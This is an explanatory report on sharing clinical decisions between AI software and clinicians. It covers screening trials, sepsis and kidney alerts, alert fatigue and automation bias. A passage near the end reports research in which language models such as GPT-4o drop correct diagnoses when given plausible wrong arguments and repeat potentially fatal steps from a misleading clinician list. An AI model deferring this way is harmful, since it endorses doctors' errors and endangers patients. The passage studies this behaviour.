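AI saves reading work, but extra arbitration offsets some of the saving. The software halved the number of ordinary readings, except for the 9% of women whose images it could not process. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the one that arbitrates every recall. Total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly estimates 32% less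 reader time and 60% more arbitration readings.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI as an extra opinion during live screening in Aberdeen. Two readers first assessed the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the AI's output. Reviewers then looked again at the 1,345 that only the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had already found cancer in 106 others. Four of the 11 had previously gone through ordinary arbitration without being recalled.

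The Aberdeen reviewers recalled 4.1% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 20% of those recalled had cancer. Both figures are slightly below those from the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD. In Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning*, the radiologist Karin Dembrower suggests that the recall rate is low because radiologists see the same things and so tend to agree with one another. If so, a panel of radiologists is a weaker check on another radiologist's judgment than it appears.

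The Aberdeen reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags and recalled 0.8% of those women. When they spent between one and two minutes, they recalled 17%. Suspicious images take longer to review, so this doesn't prove that haste led them to miss cancers. Nobody will know how many cancers they missed until the women's three-year follow-up is complete.

The Swedish MASAI trial instead let software determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software scored every examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

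*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in the Lancet in January 2026, reports the trial's final results, which cover nearly 106,000 women. Interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. That difference could easily be chance. But the trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group also had 44.2% less reading work.

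MASAI is strong evidence for letting software direct radiologists' attention. It doesn't show that software could decide alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of the scores from the benefit of the marks.

Warren and colleagues mention the bolder option of recalling women without arbitration when the software's confidence is very high. The AI would then have the final say on whether a woman has an extra examination. A hospital can tolerate more mistakes in that decision than in a decision to operate.

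### A rule that favours the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision seems likely, the system issues a command to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. If an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction, the pilots must follow the advisory.

That rule became clear only after two accidents. In January 2001, two airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own system had told them to.

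ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, reports that in both accidents a controller contradicted an advisory and a crew flew against it. Training guidance from 1997 had already told pilots to follow the system in such a conflict. But according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators found the international rules ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. FlightGlobal also reports that the Tupolev's flight manual and the Russian regulations of the time set other priorities.

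The procedures as amended in 2003 left much less room for interpretation. Pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO allows an exception when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it.

ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments, helps explain why the rule works. An advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves no time for discussion. The controller may not know that the system has issued one. If both aircraft carry the system, their advisories are coordinated, so a crew that disobeys also weakens the other crew's protection. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Pilots also learn the system's limits, for instance that it can't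 detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and they must show in regular tests that they respond correctly.

Few of these conditions hold on a ward. A sepsis alert normally leaves time to examine the patient, and no other patient's safety depends on the nurse obeying it. Hospital software also often lacks relevant information, as it did with the dialysis patient, whereas in aviation the machine may have information that the controller lacks. A large dose of fluid is harder to undo than an aircraft's climb. Hospitals could teach staff the limits of their software and test how they respond, but few physicians in the Doximity survey had clear rules for using AI.

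An automated external defibrillator comes closer to the aviation case. It analyses the heart's rhythm within seconds and won't deliver a shock unless it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. The question is narrow and delay can kill, so nobody expects the rescuer to ask for a second opinion.

Überlingen also shows the danger of giving people two conflicting rules. If a sepsis protocol requires nurses to start fluids after an alert while another policy requires them to use clinical judgement, nurses can justify either giving or withholding them and can't predict what their colleagues will do.

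### Facts and values

Everyone in a near-collision wants the same outcome, but patients want different things from treatment. Parsons and Rodman base their defence of human decisions on these differing wishes. In their commentary, reported by UVA Research News, they point out that trials often exclude people with several illnesses, or measure something other than what the patient cares about. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

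Parsons and Rodman also think that accountability improves decisions. A clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". But accountability can also make decisions worse, since fear of blame leads doctors to order tests that mainly protect themselves. Parsons and Rodman add that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. The doctor with 200 renewals to approve by noon would not meet that condition.

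Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) heard a related worry when they interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients in 2020 and 2021 for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*. Ten of the cardiologists thought clinicians should stay fully responsible for decisions made with AI. But one said that if a rule required one action for scores above 6 and another for scores below, the cardiologist would no longer be responsible. If a hospital takes a decision away from a doctor, it can't fairly blame the doctor for it.

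Pozzi and colleagues object to treating disagreement as a contest. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding. If she had to defer to the software, she would have to ignore what the patient told her. Letting her overrule it would give her no guidance on when she should. Asking a second doctor would take time, and that doctor might propose a third option.

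They would have Dr Parker use the software's output as evidence and perhaps choose a shorter course of the drug. They also warn that when the software makes the same mistake as a doctor, its agreement will make the doctor more confident in that mistake. They conclude that no standard protocol can suit every disagreement.

This is good advice about how to think, but it leaves open who decides. In the example, Dr Parker weighs the evidence and then chooses, so the decision is hers throughout. Without a rule, the most senior or most insistent person would decide. A compromise isn't necessarily safer, since a short course of treatment might leave the clot undertreated and still cause a bleed.

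The patient's fear should also count in its own right, not just as one of Dr Parker's reasons. In general, a competent adult may refuse a treatment even when the doctor and the software both recommend it. A patient can't usually demand a treatment that the doctor considers harmful, but may choose among the reasonable options. When the doctor and a reliable system disagree about a treatment, there is a fair chance that both options are reasonable, so the doctor should explain both.

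Surveys suggest that most people would follow the doctor. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, surveyed 229 patients due for scans in Cologne in early 2020. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI, while the rest were undecided or did not answer. The study's abstract gives 96.2% for the physician because it excludes patients who were undecided or did not answer. The same patients rated AI above physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science. The questionnaire did not let patients answer that they would decide for themselves.

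*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) did include that option in a survey of 844 new students in Munich in October 2019. If a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about treatment, 82.5% agreed with following the physician, 8.4% with following the algorithm and 30.5% with letting the patient choose. Students rated each statement separately, so they could agree with more than one. Both surveys predate the chatbots many patients now consult, and the students had barely begun their training.

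### What a nurse may refuse

Nurses carry out much of the treatment that doctors order and software recommends, so a rule about who has the final say is incomplete if it covers only doctors. A nurse may generally decline an order that they have good reason to think will harm the patient, because nurses are professionally responsible for their own actions, even when they follow an alert or a protocol. The details depend on local law and the employer's policy.

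The right to refuse is narrower than the right to decide. A nurse who withholds a treatment usually can't prescribe another, and must immediately tell someone who can. Doubt about an alert also doesn't justify refusing to check on the patient, since the check is harmless and the alert may be right.

A hospital can put this into a short written rule. A nurse who refuses to act on an alert states the danger, keeps watching the patient and calls the prescriber, who must decide within a fixed time, perhaps five minutes if blood pressure is dangerously low. Until the prescriber decides, the refusal works like a hard stop, and no colleague may overrule it merely by pointing to the alert.

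### Matching the arrangement to the decision

A hard stop or an arbitration panel is dangerous if the second person takes longer to respond than the patient can safely wait. Reversibility also matters, because either the software or the clinician can be allowed to start something nearly harmless, such as a repeat blood test, on fairly weak evidence. If the hospital can check later who was right, it can learn whether to give the software more power. When the person who examined the patient has information the software lacks, there is reason to let that person stop an action, and when the choice depends on values, there is reason to leave it to the patient.

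When these considerations conflict for a single alert, it helps to split the decision. For example, suspected sepsis is urgent. A bedside examination is harmless but a large dose of fluid may not be, so the software can require the examination, and a clinician should decide on the fluids.

End-of-life care also involves two decisions: whether to talk with the patient about what they want, and whether to use intensive care. An estimate that a patient may die soon can prompt the conversation. A doctor who decides against having it should give a reason, because in the study of mortality alerts, doctors' disagreement did little to improve the forecast. Even with a perfect forecast, whether another month of life is worth spending in intensive care would depend on what the patient wants.

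| | Drug interaction | Lung scan for a possible tumour | Sepsis alert | Choice about end-of-life care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually hours, but some drugs are urgent | Days | Minutes to a few hours | Usually days |
| Reversibility | Easy before the first dose, poor after a serious bleed | Easy for a repeat scan, poor for surgery or a missed cancer | Easy for an examination, harder for fluids | Often none |
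| Checkability | Good for the interaction itself, weaker for the harm avoided | Good, from later scans or tissue | Partial, because treatment changes the outcome | Only the forecast, and only later |
| Private information | Sometimes, such as past tolerance of both drugs | Some, such as old scans and operations | Often, from the bedside | A great deal, mostly the patient's |
| Dependence on values | Low | Low for the finding, higher for a biopsy | Moderate | Very high |
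| Suitable arrangement | Advice that needs a reason, with a hard stop and fast appeal for the few most dangerous combinations | Second reader with arbitration, and the patient's consent to any biopsy | AI can require a prompt examination, the prescriber decides on treatment and the nurse may pause it | Advice only, with the choice left to the patient or, if the patient is too ill, to whoever may speak for them |

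## Deciding when the AI may interrupt

If sepsis software can require a bedside examination, the hospital has to limit how often it does so. Each examination takes a nurse away from other patients, and most flagged patients will not have sepsis. After many needless trips, a nurse may develop alert fatigue and put off the next examination, even when the alert is correct, because correct and false alerts look the same on the screen.

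### How a less sensitive alert can reach more patients

Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients a day and 3% of them, or 12, are deteriorating. Its warning software can run at a setting with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or at a quieter one with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| False alerts | 38.8 | 11.6 |
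| Positive predictive value | 20% | 38% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on (assumed) | 30% | 70% |
| Deteriorating patients reached | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Needless checks | 11.6 | 8.1 |

The quieter setting detects fewer deteriorating patients, but staff respond to more of them if the assumed response rates are right. The sensitive setting produces a third more correct alerts, so it gets more patients a response as long as its response rate is more than three-quarters of the quieter setting's. For example, if staff act on 70% of alerts at the quieter setting, they would need to act on more than 52.5% at the sensitive one. A hospital needs to know how its own staff respond to each setting to choose well between them.

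Limited staff time could also explain the figures in the table. Staff act on about 14 alerts a day at the sensitive setting and 13 at the quieter one, and a ward that only has time for about 14 checks a day would produce nearly the same figures. Its nurses might read every alert and believe most of them, yet still leave 34 of the 48 at the sensitive setting unanswered, so telling them to take alerts more seriously would not help.

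The example also assumes that staff act on true and false alerts at the same rate. If they can pick out the sickest patients with a glance at the chart, the sensitive setting will do better than it does in the table.

### Fatigue, wrong advice and poor display

Clinicians also override alerts for reasons other than fatigue. The advice may be wrong, as some of the Boston paracetamol warnings probably were. A doctor who reads such a warning carefully will dismiss it, and the hospital should correct the rule behind it. The advice may also be right but badly displayed. If a potentially fatal interaction appears in the same grey box as a trivial one, a doctor can read the warning and still underestimate the danger. With fatigue, the problem is all the other alerts, which have led the doctor to stop reading them.

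Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest a way to distinguish these causes. If clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, whatever its relevance, fatigue is the likelier explanation. They discuss a 2014 outpatient study in which override rates varied widely by type. Prescribers didn't override interaction alerts most often, but those alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides. The prescribers may have misjudged them, or the alerts may not have made the danger clear. In that case, showing the severity more plainly might help more than making the alerts more specific, which could remove a needed warning. The test isn't conclusive, because a doctor can tire of one type of alert and keep reading another.

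Researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians, and only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, had a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts appeared and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. The number of alerts is only a possible cause of fatigue, so a hospital that halves its alerts can't yet say that it has reduced fatigue. Override rates don't isolate fatigue either, because clinicians also override alerts that are wrong or poorly displayed.

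Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences on how staff respond. Accepting a valid alert and dismissing an irrelevant one both count as appropriate. If an update adds useless alerts and doctors rightly dismiss them, the override rate rises but the new measure does not register fatigue. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical, and nobody has tested it yet.

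Like the share of appropriate overrides, the measure can be high even when most alerts are bad and nobody reads them. If only five alerts in 100 are valid and careful staff become so tired that they dismiss every alert, the measure falls only from 100% to 95%. A hospital should therefore track responses to valid alerts separately. The baseline is also a problem, because staff who have clicked through a system's alerts for ten years may have been tired of them before anyone began measuring.

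### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, seems well suited to an alert. It is common in hospitals, causes no symptoms of its own and often goes unrecorded, and a computer can detect it from routine blood tests. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to alerts or usual care.

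In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's chart. Once that person agreed or disagreed with it, they didn't see it again for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to a list of tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. The trial generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, including the silent alerts that the software logged for the usual-care group.

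Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, received dialysis or progressed to a more severe stage of kidney injury. Alert fatigue doesn't fully explain why the alerts didn't improve these outcomes, because clinicians did respond somewhat. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and started intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. Kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so noticing it more often may not help the patient.

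At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, which was still hard to explain by chance. The death rate at those hospitals two years before the trial was also 8.6%, so the usual-care group's rate was not unusually low.

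However, the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only afterwards. Subtracting the non-teaching hospitals' figures from the totals gives death rates at the four teaching hospitals of 7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without, but this difference could easily be chance. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group. Anyone who takes the harm at the non-teaching hospitals at face value should therefore also consider that the alerts may have saved lives at the teaching hospitals.

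Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the deaths. Extra fluids, medication changes and the number of other alerts clinicians received did not explain them. The alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important work or pressured them to act when no action was needed. The researchers had not asked patients for consent, partly because they expected an informational pop-up to carry minimal risk. They concluded that this assumption was wrong.

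A later trial in the same health system tested more specific alerts on 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three types of drug that can affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert appeared at most once a day for each clinician, when they opened the patient's order screen. It named the drug and linked to the page where they could stop it. Clinicians stopped such a drug within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. Of the patients with the alert, 23.1% died, received dialysis or had their kidney injury progress, compared with 25.3% of those without it (relative risk 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01), so the trial did not establish that the alert improved these outcomes.

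The alert made the least difference where doctors already knew what to do. They stopped the painkillers for 79% of patients without an alert and 82% with one. Among patients taking a proton pump inhibitor, the bad outcomes were less common with the alert (27%) than without it (31%). But stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that effect, and one favourable result among three drug classes could be chance.

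Pooled results are also mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less progression of the injury, more visits from kidney specialists and more dialysis, but not with lower mortality. More dialysis could mean timely or unnecessary treatment.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts have a better chance of helping, because sepsis is treatable and delay is dangerous. The most encouraging result comes from a 2022 study of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, in which patients died less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study compared prompt with slow responses among patients the software had already flagged, so it can't show how they would have fared without an alert.

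Prompt confirmation may also reflect an easier case or a better-staffed ward, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared TREWS, but clearance doesn't remove the confounding from that comparison.

In the outside test of Epic's first sepsis model, only about one alert in eight was correct, yet the model missed two-thirds of cases. Reducing both interruptions and missed cases would have required a better model, because a lower alert threshold would have interrupted staff even more often and a higher one would have missed more cases.

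Randomized trials avoid comparing fast responders with slow ones. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, found seven such trials up to June 2024, with 3,409 patients. The pooled odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients in the alert groups received them only about five minutes sooner on average.

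*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* appears more favourable. It pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death, with an interval that did not include zero. The two estimates are close and differ mainly in precision. But since Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven randomized trials in any hospital setting, most of the 18 studies were probably not randomized. The review's narrower interval accounts for chance but not for other changes hospitals made at the same time.

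*Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups, called NHS Trusts, to study the introduction of sepsis screening tools. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. The reduction was statistically significant in two of the three Trusts that introduced a tool, after adjusting for trends that began before the tools were introduced.

SCREEN, a randomized trial by Arabi and colleagues published in JAMA, is much larger than the seven earlier trials combined. According to Critical Care Reviews, it covered 60,055 patients on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. At first the software ran on every ward without showing alerts. The researchers then turned the alerts on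 for one group of wards after another, in random order.

By day 90, 3.2% of patients on wards with alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on wards without. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). Adjustment can change the result this much because wards got their alerts later in the trial, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients on wards with alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on wards without, and more of them had weakened immune systems. If the later patients were sicker, the alerts could have reduced deaths even though the unadjusted death rates were almost equal.

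Some adjustment was necessary, but the estimated benefit depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the article's conclusion for omitting the unadjusted difference and the fact that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Both omissions matter to a hospital deciding whether the alerts are worth the interruptions.

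SCREEN also found possible harms. With alerts, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency call for a patient in cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Staff gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of patients whose alerts were visible and 6.8% of those whose alerts were silent. The trial doesn't establish that the extra treatment caused the harms, but a hospital that adopts such an alert should count them along with deaths.

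A smaller trial at a Thai hospital tested a machine-learning alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46. An alert can save little time where staff already treat sepsis within an hour.

### Advice that waits to be opened

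A hospital can avoid interruptions by showing the AI's advice only when a clinician opens it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Nature Medicine study of this arrangement. Shaked, a system built on several large language models, was available in one of two parallel emergency units for four weeks, during which the units saw 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a physician would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

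If that hourly decline were constant, a physician with a 50% chance of opening Shaked at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion, but it may also reflect changes during the shift in how crowded the department is or which patients are still waiting. Physicians also used the system selectively, and their odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The fall over four weeks could partly be due to novelty wearing off.

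The study suggests that good advice can go unread when reading it takes an extra step. It isn't evidence of alert fatigue, because it measured whether physicians opened a tool, and nearly all the sampled advice was appropriate. The system also didn't clearly save time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations took 9.4 minutes less with Shaked, but that difference could be due to chance. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers claimed much larger savings of an hour in the time to admit a patient and 25 minutes in the wait for a specialist. The study measured somewhat different intervals, but savings of that size should have shortened some patients' stays.

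### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to switch off alerts that clinicians nearly always override for good reason. Duplicate-drug alerts are a candidate, since reviewers in the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues approved 98% of overrides. Switching them off would still remove about 20 needed warnings for every 1,000 overrides, and any that prescribers had heeded. A high override rate alone is a poor reason to switch off an alert, because the overrides may be wrong. The same reviewers approved almost no overrides of the kidney alerts.

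Removing a narrower set of alerts is safer. The Boston hospital, for example, could have dropped most of its warnings about routine potassium and magnesium orders and kept its other kidney alerts. Hospitals can use override records to identify useless alerts, but they need a trial to find out whether clinicians then pay more attention to the remaining ones.

Tiering keeps all the alerts but lets only the most serious ones interrupt nurses. If the two settings in the worked example are two thresholds on one tool, the sensitive setting adds about 30 alerts a day, of which only 8% are correct. The hospital could interrupt nurses for the quieter setting's 19 alerts and put the other 30 or so on a list. Given the experience with Shaked, the hospital should not assume that anyone will read the list, so a named nurse should review it at set times.

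The evidence for tiering is weak. Ray and colleagues infer from override patterns that alerts should show severity more clearly. The Kenyan trial compared colour-coded advice with no assistant at all, so it can't show whether the colours helped. The top tier needn't block an order, since blocking orders led to delays in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial.

There is some randomized evidence for changing who receives an alert. In Wilson and colleagues' trial, alerts reached a median of seven clinicians per patient, each of whom could assume that another would act, but no nurse or pharmacist received them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. The intervention combined a warning flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0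 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital during the next 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1.

That 42-minute gain is far larger than the five-minute average in Ein Alshaeba and colleagues' review. But the trial tested the flag and the message together, so we can't tell how much the pharmacist contributed. It makes sense to send an alert to someone who can act on it directly, provided the hospital also stops sending it to people who can't, so that it doesn't just interrupt one more person.

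Before letting the software interrupt staff, a hospital can run it silently on current patients. That will show how many alerts to expect each day, how many are correct and how often staff began treatment before the alert. It can't show how staff will respond, because nobody sees the alerts. The next step is to switch the alerts on for randomly chosen patients or wards and compare outcomes, as the kidney and SCREEN trials did.

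Someone must then check the results at each hospital. The board monitoring Wilson and colleagues' trial reviewed the data four times during the trial, but those analyses did not show results for each hospital separately. The two hospitals where deaths rose had only 13% of the patients, so even a large increase there would hardly have changed the overall figures.

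## Arranging the consultation so that two independent judgements are heard

The effect of an AI's output on a clinician depends partly on whether the clinician has already formed a view. Two judgements formed separately are more useful than two that influenced each other, because a mistake by the clinician or the AI then usually leads to a disagreement, and someone can review the case.

Take the earlier example of an AI that is right in 90% of yes/no cases and an expert who is right in 80%, with independent errors. Suppose that the expert sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where they would otherwise have differed. Out of 100 cases:

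| | Separate judgements | Expert sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Disagreement | 26 | 13 |
| Expert's answer right | 80 | 85 |

Showing the expert the AI's answer first improves the expert's answers, but it triples the errors on which the two agree, which nobody will question. A perfect arbitrator who reviewed every disagreement would raise accuracy to 98% if the expert and the AI judged separately, and to 94% if the expert saw the AI's answer first. If nobody reviews disagreements and the expert decides, the hospital does better by showing the AI's answer first. Separate judgements are therefore worth protecting mainly where someone reviews the disagreements.

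### How the AI's answer changes the expert's

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels attributed to an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

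In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, though it had no effect.

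In the first experiment, the labels partly caused the results that seemed to confirm them. Because physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared recoveries without counting doses would have concluded that the AI was right. A hospital could make the same mistake if its staff treat patients according to a model's predictions and then check the predictions against the results. But this effect can't explain the second experiment, where recovery rates were equal.

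The physicians could judge only from labels and outcomes, and nobody had warned them that the AI might be wrong. The study also had no group without labels, so we can't attribute all of their belief in a useless drug to the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels do explain why physicians thought the drug worked better in one group than in the other.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of participants consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate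 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the drop on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. But the comparison group had correct advice for every case, so part of the drop reflects help that the physicians given flawed advice didn't get. The trial can't show how much worse those physicians did than they would have done without any AI.

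Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

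People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. A colleague who arbitrates a dispute should therefore examine the case before learning what anyone else concluded.

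Showing the AI's answer late carries the opposite risk, that doctors will dismiss it too readily (algorithm aversion), because accepting a different diagnosis from the one they wrote down means admitting a mistake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research on why people resist changing their decisions, including a finding that they feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the results.

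### How the expert's view changes the AI's

A language model's answer also shifts when a clinician states a view first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published case records with 21 configurations of eight models. Each model received the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. An expert version of the list included the right diagnosis, while a misleading version left it out and proposed steps an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

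The expert list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The gain is hard to interpret, since a model could get it just by copying the list. The loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and 30% of them in more than half of the runs. The same version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% of them at least once.

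The researchers also presented arguments against the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o changed its answer every time it was wrong and the argument was right, but also 97% of the time when it was right and the argument was plausible but wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by only 100/97, or 1.03. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted about 27% of the correct arguments and 6% of the wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by about four. But it would also reject nearly three in four valid corrections from clinicians.

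Admitting uncertainty helps and takes almost no time. The misleading list reduced how often GPT-5 included the right diagnosis, from 75.5% to 65.1%. Stating that the clinician was not confident closed that gap and preserved the benefit of the expert list, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. If a model agrees too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for its own analysis before entering any opinion.

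Keeping the two judgements independent is harder when the software reads the patient's record. A referral letter may already name a suspected diagnosis, so the model can receive a doctor's opinion without anyone typing it in. The tested models are no longer the newest, but a hospital can run the same check on its own system by submitting the same case with and without a wrong diagnosis.

### A trial of separate judgements

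Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), customised GPT-4 to compare its judgement with a physician's. They instructed it to analyse the case, list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with it. Twenty-seven could see the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first with ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then submitted their answers to the AI and could revise them.

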